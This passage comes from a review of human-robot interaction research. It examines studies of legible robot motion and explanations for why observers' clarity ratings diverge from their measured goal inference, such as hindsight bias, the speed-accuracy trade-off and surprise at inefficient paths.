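Even in a hallway, a very early signal may confuse people. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings that moves from the middle of the corridor to the side when someone approaches. In a pilot with ten people, an operator moved the robot aside at different distances. People found the robot uncomfortably close when it moved at 6 metres, but some found the movement confusing at 10 metres.

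A robot that moves aside 10 metres from a person should score extremely well on the conflict-resolution measure, since the path is clear for several seconds before the two meet. But at that distance, the person may not realise that the robot is moving because of them, and might think it is heading for a door, for example. The pilot was small and the comments were informal, so they only suggest that a robot can clear the path without making its intent clear.

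The researchers chose 8 metres and ran a study with 42 people. They compared a robot that made this early move with one that stopped 1.2 metres from the person, one that slowed down at the same distance, and one that kept its speed and swerved only at short range. When the person and the robot met head-on, people rated the early move as significantly safer, smoother and more polite than the other three. At blind corners, where the robot couldn't see anyone 8 metres away, no behaviour was significantly better and people's preferences varied widely.

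These ratings of general impressions show that people like a robot to make room early, which fits the competence ratings in the other hallway, but not whether anyone knew beforehand which side it would take. In the pilot, people also saw a robot that drove along one side of the corridor from the start. Although this left them a clear path, some felt anxious because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position.

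In *Evaluating Directional Cost Models in Navigation* (2014), Kruse, Kirsch and colleagues had 17 people walk across the path of a PR2, the two-armed robot from the animation study. With one planner, the robot swerved because it kept changing its route to stay away from the person. With the other, it stayed on a straight line and slowed down to let the person pass. People rated the second behaviour as less confusing.

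The researchers made sure participants knew what the robot was trying to do, then asked how confusing its behaviour was. They deliberately didn't ask people to guess the goal, pointing out that a robot can be very legible in one respect while hiding something else. The study therefore measures whether the motion made sense to people who already knew the robot's goal, which is closer to predictability than to legibility.

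In Kruse and colleagues' preliminary trials, some people also became uncomfortable if the robot sped up even slightly while it was braking or waiting. The researchers think these people feared it was about to accelerate to full speed. Such a small change in speed would barely affect a prediction of clearance that assumes constant velocity.

### Watching instead of walking

Three studies of mobile robots showed people videos and asked them where the robot was going. The videos gave viewers no chance to step aside, and none of the studies also asked them to rate how clear the motion was.

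In the *Legibot* study, 132 online viewers guessed which of two people a service robot was approaching. Each viewer saw only one planner's path and could also answer "not sure". More viewers named the right person with the legible planner than with the baseline during the first and second quarters of the path (p < .0001 for both). The difference was not significant during the third quarter (p = .53), perhaps because the robot's position by then made its goal clear with either planner.

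The researchers corrected for testing three parts of the path. They also combined the parts into one score, weighting the first part 55 per cent, the second 27 and the third 18. The legible planner's average was between 0.75 and 0.85, and the baseline's was between 0.5 and 0.6.

So the motion helped people infer the goal early, at least on video, but we don't know whether they would also have called it clearer. The researchers note that their method can make the robot zigzag to avoid seeming to head for someone else, and viewers might well dislike that even if it helps them.

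#### Planning for one diner

Taylor and colleagues asked the same kind of question continuously. Their 300 online viewers sat at a table in a simulated restaurant and watched a robot waiter approach either their table or another one. They moved a slider to show how confident they were that the robot was heading to each table, and the video played only while they held the slider. Five seats faced different ways, so some viewers saw much more of the room than others.

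Viewpoint matters for a mobile robot as it does for an arm, but a mobile robot can also leave the observer's view. A viewer in the worst seat saw the robot only 25 per cent of the time when its path was planned for an observer who could see everything, and about 44 per cent of the time when the path was planned for that seat.

Two of the study's metrics measure how well viewers inferred the robot's goal. "Clarity" is the average confidence that viewers placed in the correct table, not a rating of how clear the motion looked, so it rises when they are both right and sure. The "envelope of readiness" is the last unbroken stretch of the path during which the slider was on the correct side, outside a narrow middle band that counted as unsure. Its threshold is low, because a viewer who leans only slightly towards the correct table already counts as ready.

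Paths planned for a particular seat improved both measures for viewers with a poor view of the room, but not for viewers who could already see most of it. When the robot was coming to the viewers' own table, some of the personalized paths also made them waver more, so a path can keep people correct for longer and still confuse them more often. In the second-worst seat, viewers became uncertain again an average of 0.81 times per video with the path planned for that seat and 0.38 times with the path planned for an observer who could see everything (p < .001).

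The researchers blame sharp turns. Their planner scores how well the robot's position fits each table, but viewers seem to have paid more attention to which way it was facing. A robot can be much nearer to one table and still appear to be driving past it.

Viewers' comments support this. When asked what was hard to understand, 89 people mentioned sudden changes of direction. When asked how they would make their own path clear if they were the server, 156 mentioned eye contact or gaze and 88 mentioned a direct or straight path. Every path in the study was planned to be legible to somebody, so the study had no plainly direct path for comparison. The comments therefore can't show whether viewers would have inferred the goal sooner from the motion they recommended.

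#### The table or the direction

The smallest study comes closest to comparing people's inferences with their ratings. In *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* (2014), Lichtenthäler and Kirsch reanalysed an experiment in which 16 people watched simulated videos of a robot and a person crossing paths in an office. Each video stopped when the two were close, and viewers said which of three tables the robot was heading for and how it would change direction. After watching the rest, they said whether they had expected the robot's behaviour and rated how surprising, safe, comfortable and reliable it seemed.

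Viewers named the right table in 67 to 83 per cent of cases and the right direction in 44 to 69 per cent, depending on which of the four navigation methods the robot used. The two kinds of success were only weakly correlated (.16), and they related differently to what viewers said afterwards.

| What viewers reported | Correlation with naming the right table | Correlation with naming the right direction |
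|---|---|---|
| The behaviour was expected | .37 | .54 |
| Safety | −.08 | .24 |
| Comfort | .03 | .23 |
| Reliability | .001 | .28 |

Viewers who knew which way the robot would move next rated it, to some extent, as safer, more comfortable and more reliable, but viewers who knew which table it was going to did not. This fits the hallway results, where the destination made little difference to anyone and the passing side mattered a great deal. Researchers can therefore find that ratings and inference agree or disagree in the same data, depending on whether they test inference of the destination or of the next movement.

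The correlations are modest, however. Even the correlation of .28 for reliability means correct predictions account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers describe the experiment as a pilot, and their analysis appears to treat all 192 answers as independent, although each person gave 12.

Viewers gave their ratings after seeing how the encounter ended. In the second part of a video, the robot might wait, spin around or collide with the person. Collisions are hard to predict and likely to be rated unsafe, so a few such videos could produce the correlation between prediction and safety even if no viewer's rating depended on whether they had predicted correctly.

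## Why do ratings and measured inference come apart?

A person's rating of a motion can change once they know how it ended, or because they like the robot. How soon they guess the goal depends partly on how cautious they are. The robot studies described earlier directly tested only one likely reason why the two measures disagree, surprise at an inefficient path. Most of the evidence for the other reasons comes from experiments on how people judge traffic accidents, avoid obstacles and read each other's movements.

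### Knowing how the movement ended

Someone who has just watched a robot arm pick up the right-hand cup can't easily judge the motion as if they didn't know which cup it would take. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, link it to general overconfidence and to settling on one explanation of the past while neglecting other reasonable ones.

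Hindsight also affects people's judgements of what others can see. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which a cover hid all but a small part of each picture, often leaving too little to identify it. Children and adults who had seen the whole picture overestimated how likely a newcomer was to guess it. A half-finished reach similarly shows only part of the motion.

In the tea study, people rated the motion after seeing which cups the robot took. If this knowledge moved every clarity rating halfway to the top of a 7-point scale, a direct reach that would have got 4 in mid-movement would get 5.5, and an exaggerated one that would have got 6 would get 6.5. The difference would shrink from 2 points to 1, which is harder to detect. This could partly explain why the tea study's timings showed a benefit that didn't appear in its ratings, but nobody collected mid-reach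 ratings to compare.

Hindsight bias can also reverse with moving images. In *The Propensity Effect*, participants judged how likely a traffic accident was from either a computer animation or a text with diagrams. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animation. But when people judged the animation at a point just before the accident, those who didn't know the outcome were surer of it than those who did. For a robot arm, this suggests that hindsight makes the early part of a reach seem clearer, but an observer who watches only until the arm has almost reached the cup may be surer of the goal than one who has seen the grasp.

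*The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents* (Calvillo and Gomes, 2010) used a method much like a legibility test. One group watched eight animations and stopped each when they were certain that an accident would happen. The other group first watched each animation to the end, then replayed it and stopped it when they thought a newcomer would be certain. The second group stopped closer to the accident. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but the bias normally predicts the opposite, that people who know the outcome will think a newcomer needs to see less. The first group also judged their own certainty, while the second judged someone else's. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about which way hindsight would shift a clarity rating.

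The wording of the question matters too. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable afterwards than they had beforehand, but remembered their own expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. So ratings of "the motion was clear" and "I could tell where it was going" might shift in opposite directions once people know the goal. The hallway study's clarity item was the second kind of statement.

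Researchers could test for hindsight bias in robot studies by showing some people only the first half of a reach and others the whole reach, then asking both groups to rate the first half. It may also be possible to reduce the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), people who had already made a hindsight judgement gave lower probability estimates when asked to judge without hindsight. Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations for an outcome also helps, so a rater could first describe how the same early movement might have ended at the other cup.

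### Caution that looks like slow inference

People who watch more of a movement before answering are right more often, but they answer later. Heitz (2014), *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this *speed–accuracy trade-off* in animals from insects to primates. *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* sets out the usual explanation, in which people collect evidence until it passes a threshold, then answer. A lower threshold makes answers faster but less accurate.

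A simple version of this model shows how caution can hide a benefit. Suppose a motion supplies evidence for the right goal at an average rate of $v$ per second, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. The observer answers when the running total reaches $a$ in favour of either goal. Then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2va)}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

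The table uses $v = 0.5$ for a direct reach and $v = 0.8$ for an exaggerated one. The hasty observer's threshold is 1.5 and the cautious observer's is 3.

| Observer and motion | Right answers | Mean time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty, direct reach | 82% | 1.9 s |
| Hasty, exaggerated reach | 92% | 1.6 s |
| Cautious, direct reach | 95% | 5.4 s |
| Cautious, exaggerated reach | 99% | 3.7 s |

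For either observer, the exaggerated reach leads to faster and more accurate answers. But if people are hasty when the robot moves normally and cautious when it moves oddly, they will take 1.9 seconds to answer for the direct reach and 3.7 for the exaggerated one, even though the exaggerated reach gives them more evidence per second. On a 10-second video, the direct reach would even get a slightly higher time-and-accuracy score, about 0.66 compared with 0.63. Dragan similarly attributes the late but mostly correct answers about the human actor to people being less willing to commit themselves when they see odd movement.

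Confidence ratings can also fail to show a difference between motions when viewers are cautious. If everyone stops the video only once they are 90 per cent sure, they will all report being about 90 per cent sure, whichever motion they watched, and the motions will differ only in how long people took. If the researchers stop the video at a fixed point, confidence can differ, as it did in Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up.

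A person can also have different certainty thresholds for different actions. In the tea study, naming the wrong colour aloud had little consequence, but collecting the wrong ingredients wasted time. People may have named the cup while still fairly unsure, then looked back at the arm to be surer before finishing the order.

*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* makes the general point that neither speed nor accuracy alone shows how capable someone is, because both depend on how that person trades one for the other. Presenting each condition in a separate block can make this problem worse. According to *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, a meta-analysis with simulations, blocking can produce a negative correlation between how much a harder condition slows people down and how many more errors they make in it. This is presumably because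 people adjust their caution to the block, so some slow down and others make more mistakes. The tea and hallway studies both gave people one kind of motion per round, which would have allowed them to adjust in this way.

Robot researchers have partly tested the role of thresholds by comparing videos that observers stopped when they chose with videos that stopped at a fixed point. A more direct test would be to ask some observers to be quick and others to be careful, then check whether the motions rank in the same order for both groups. The experiments that let observers stop the video, including Kebüde and colleagues', did not vary observers' caution in this way.

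### Surprise at an inefficient path

An observer can name the right cup and still doubt the answer if the arm's path makes little sense for either cup. The 2013 observer model can't represent this doubt as it stands, but it can if one more possibility is added to its list of goals.

In the earlier scene with two cups, a perfectly efficient reach for either cup has a weight of 1. As in the original model, each unit of extra distance divides the weight by about 2.7. The added possibility that the robot is doing something else has a fixed weight of 0.05 wherever the hand goes. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three weights gives the probabilities in the last three columns.

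| Position of the hand | Right cup, if the observer must choose a cup | Right cup | Wrong cup | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 1), on the direct path | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1), on a small detour | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| (3, 1), on a large detour | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

On the large detour, the right cup is still about five times as probable as the wrong one, so an observer who has to pick a cup will usually pick correctly. But that observer now gives the right cup only about an even chance. Accuracy stays high while confidence falls because the observer is seriously considering an explanation that the question about the cups leaves out. The weight of 0.05 is arbitrary, but any fixed weight has the same effect once the detour is long enough.

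Dragan and Srinivasa found this pattern in their experiment with the widest detour, which makes surprise the best-tested explanation. In the tea study, one participant reported feeling less confident with the functional motion when only one cup was left, despite knowing which cup the robot would take. This suggests that odd motion can lower confidence even when there is nothing to infer.

Cohen and colleagues give a related explanation for why people were less confident when Spot signaled with its body. They suggest that the movements were informative but that people did not consistently see them as reliable. This explanation fits the results for Spot's lights better than surprise at an odd path does, because a light doesn't change the robot's path or posture. With lights, about 58 per cent of predictions were right, far more than without a signal, but the researchers don't list lights among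 the signals that significantly changed confidence. People may have been unsure what the lights meant.

#### When people exaggerate for each other

Inefficient movement doesn't always cause doubt, since people use it to communicate. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) presents a theory that people deliberately alter their movements to make their goals easier to tell apart. A volleyball player may exaggerate a movement to show a teammate where the pass is going, or to mislead an opponent. The theory is close to the idea of legibility in robot planning.

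In *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, McEllin describes an experiment by Sacheli and colleagues in which two people had to grasp a bottle at the same moment, but only the leader knew whether to grasp the top or the bottom. Leaders exaggerated the height of their movement and the opening of their hand more than followers did. McEllin also cites studies in which people stopped giving such signals when their partner already had the information. If observers expect the same restraint from robots, an exaggerated reach for the only cup on the table should seem odd to them, even though they know the goal.

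McEllin then tested how observers interpret exaggeration, in seven experiments with 20 people each. Participants watched a dot that represented the head of a xylophone mallet moving from key to key. In the first experiment, they decided whether the player was alone or playing in time with a partner who didn't know the tune. McEllin varied the height and duration of the strokes by 25 per cent in each direction, and each person judged 180 sequences. The higher the strokes, the more often people said the player had a partner (p < .001). Higher strokes also made people more likely to say a player was teaching rather than playing alone. Height had a much weaker effect when people chose between teaching and playing with a partner (p = .041).

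The change in duration had no significant effect in the first experiment. In later experiments, where the slowest sequences took twice as long as the fastest, people interpreted slower playing as a sign of teaching or of playing with a partner. McEllin concludes that the change in the first experiment was not noticeable enough.

These judgements had no right answers, because McEllin had constructed all the sequences from recordings of people who were playing alone and not trying to communicate anything. The experiments show that people see exaggeration as a sign that someone is trying to communicate, but they don't show that people can tell what the message is. The tea study's legibility scale included ratings of how hard the robot was trying to help. A swing to the right could likewise raise those ratings without helping people infer which cup was the robot's goal.

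Very large exaggeration may also fail to convey its meaning. People were less likely to see slow playing as teaching when the downstroke took up an especially large share of each movement. McEllin suggests that the player then seemed hesitant or clumsy. The result was unexpected and came from one of many comparisons, but people had similar doubts about the dot's widest detour.

### Ease and liking

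People who find a robot pleasant to work with may rate everything about it more highly, including how clear its motion was. Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, discuss how hindsight bias relates to how easily people take something in. They warn that animations can make people overconfident by presenting events clearly while hiding gaps in the underlying data. A smooth, lively robot could have a similar effect, since its movement may be easy to watch but reveal little about its goal.

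*Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) distinguishes movements that show an observer what someone intends, help partners coordinate, or emotionally affect or please an audience. The robot Simon's amplified gestures clearly entertained people. A general rating of the motion can reflect all three functions, while a guess about the goal depends only on the information the motion gives about it.

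If ratings spill over in this way, they should rise together, even on items that the motion shouldn't affect. The close correlation between ratings in Liu and colleagues' arm study fits this, but it would also fit a motion that really improved both intuitiveness and collaboration. In another part of McEllin's work, people watched two dots that supposedly represented partners improvising together. The way the dots' movements matched affected both how much the partners seemed to like each other and how beautiful the performance looked. One feature of a movement can therefore change several ratings without one rating influencing another.

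The tea study gives some reason to doubt that spillover affects every rating equally. People rated the robot's goal as slightly easier to predict when its motion was legible, but they did not report feeling safer.

Researchers could isolate spillover by keeping a robot's motion identical and changing how much people like it, for example by giving it a friendlier voice before the task. If clarity ratings rose and goal guesses stayed the same, liking probably caused the higher ratings. The PR2 and Simon experiments can't show this because the researchers changed the movement itself.

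### Cues that people use without noticing

People can act on something they have seen but be unable to report it afterwards. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, put a signboard on a campus path and watched 141 people pass it without walking into it. About five metres further on, the researchers asked people whether they had passed an obstacle and, if they didn't mention the sign, whether they had passed a signboard. Of those who answered, 37 per cent of people talking on a phone didn't know they had passed one, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

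Only 63 per cent of the phone users agreed to answer, compared with 92 per cent of the others, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Hyman and colleagues suspect that the phone users who refused were the most absorbed in their calls, which would make the true difference larger. They also acknowledge that people may have noticed the sign and quickly forgotten it.

To reduce this problem, they clipped three dollar bills to a branch that hung over a path at head height. Of 396 people, all but 12 avoided the branch, but only 70 stopped to examine or take the money. Six per cent of people using phones stopped, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. However, people could avoid the branch without seeing the money, and someone in a hurry could have noticed the money and left it there. The signboard is better evidence because people failed to report the same object they had walked around.

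Research on hand movements suggests that people can pick up intentions in a similar way. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues, 2023) reports that information about intention in a movement primed people's predictions of the action, and describes people's access to this information as rapid and implicit. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016), observers used only some of the features that distinguished one intention from another, and how well they could tell intentions apart varied between movements.

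The effect may be weak outside controlled displays. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) showed 30 people a richer, more natural scene in which someone grasped an object either to drink from it or to move it. They found only "anecdotal" evidence, a statistical term for very weak support, that people could tell the two intentions apart.

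If people use a robot's cues without noticing, its motion should change how they move but not how they rate it, especially when they are distracted. The second hallway study had this pattern. Goyal and colleagues used an observer model that divides the cost of each path by an inattention parameter, $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the model observer's beliefs approach an even guess, so if legible motion helps people by letting them infer intent, distraction should weaken that benefit. The researchers found no evidence that distraction weakened it.

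People may have responded to the robot without consciously inferring its intent. But a robot can also make walking easier just by getting out of the way, as the earlier example of the inattentive walker showed. Among distracted people, Social Momentum's advantage over the non-legible planner grew with walking speed, from 0.12 m/s² for slower walkers to 0.25 m/s² for faster ones. Either explanation could account for this, because faster walkers have less time to think and also have to brake harder if a robot blocks them.

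Nobody asked the distracted walkers what they had noticed. Researchers could adapt Hyman and colleagues' method by asking people, just after they passed the robot, which way it had moved. If people who couldn't say had still adjusted to its early movements, that would be much better evidence that people respond to cues they don't notice.

### Agreement between motions and within people

Even when the motion with higher ratings also has higher accuracy, the ratings may not show which observers understood it. Suppose 100 people watch motion A and another 100 watch motion B. For A, 60 name the right goal and the average clarity rating is 4. For B, 80 name the right goal and the average is 5. B scores higher on both measures, but the averages could be the same whether or not the people who named the right goal gave higher ratings than those who didn't.

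| Pattern | A: right observers | A: wrong observers | B: right observers | B: wrong observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings don't reflect who was right | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ratings partly reflect who was right | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

In the first pattern, ratings are useful for choosing between the motions, but a person's rating doesn't indicate whether that person inferred the goal correctly. This could happen if B looks clearer to everyone, including the people it misleads.

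Combining the two groups would hide this. In the first pattern, observers who were right gave an average rating of 4.57 across both groups, and those who were wrong gave 4.33. This difference arises only because more of the right observers had watched B, but it could be mistaken for evidence that people partly knew whether they were right. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch appear to have combined four navigation methods when they correlated correct predictions with ratings, so differences between the methods could explain some of the correlations they reported.

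Psychologists who study confidence avoid this mistake by separating how high people's ratings are from how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One way to measure how well they distinguish them is to repeatedly pick a right and a wrong answer about the same motion at random and check which has the higher confidence rating. If the right answer has the higher rating half the time, counting each tie as half, confidence carries no information about correctness.

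People's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which of them misunderstood the motion. If all 100 people who watched motion A said they were 60 per cent sure, they would be perfectly calibrated, because 60 of them were right. But a robot couldn't use their answers to identify the 40 who were wrong.

Faster answers can be more accurate when we compare motions but less accurate when we compare people. In the threshold example, observers answered faster and more accurately when they saw the exaggerated reach, but for either motion, the cautious observer was slower and more accurate than the hasty one. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* similarly concludes from real data that a group can do worse on both measures in one condition even if individuals rank differently on the two.

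Cohen and colleagues' data would allow a comparison between the ratings each person gave when they were right and when they were wrong. This would remove the effect of some people giving higher ratings to everything. The comparison would also have to account for the kind of signal, because people could otherwise seem to know when they were right only because they were surer about text than about a lean.
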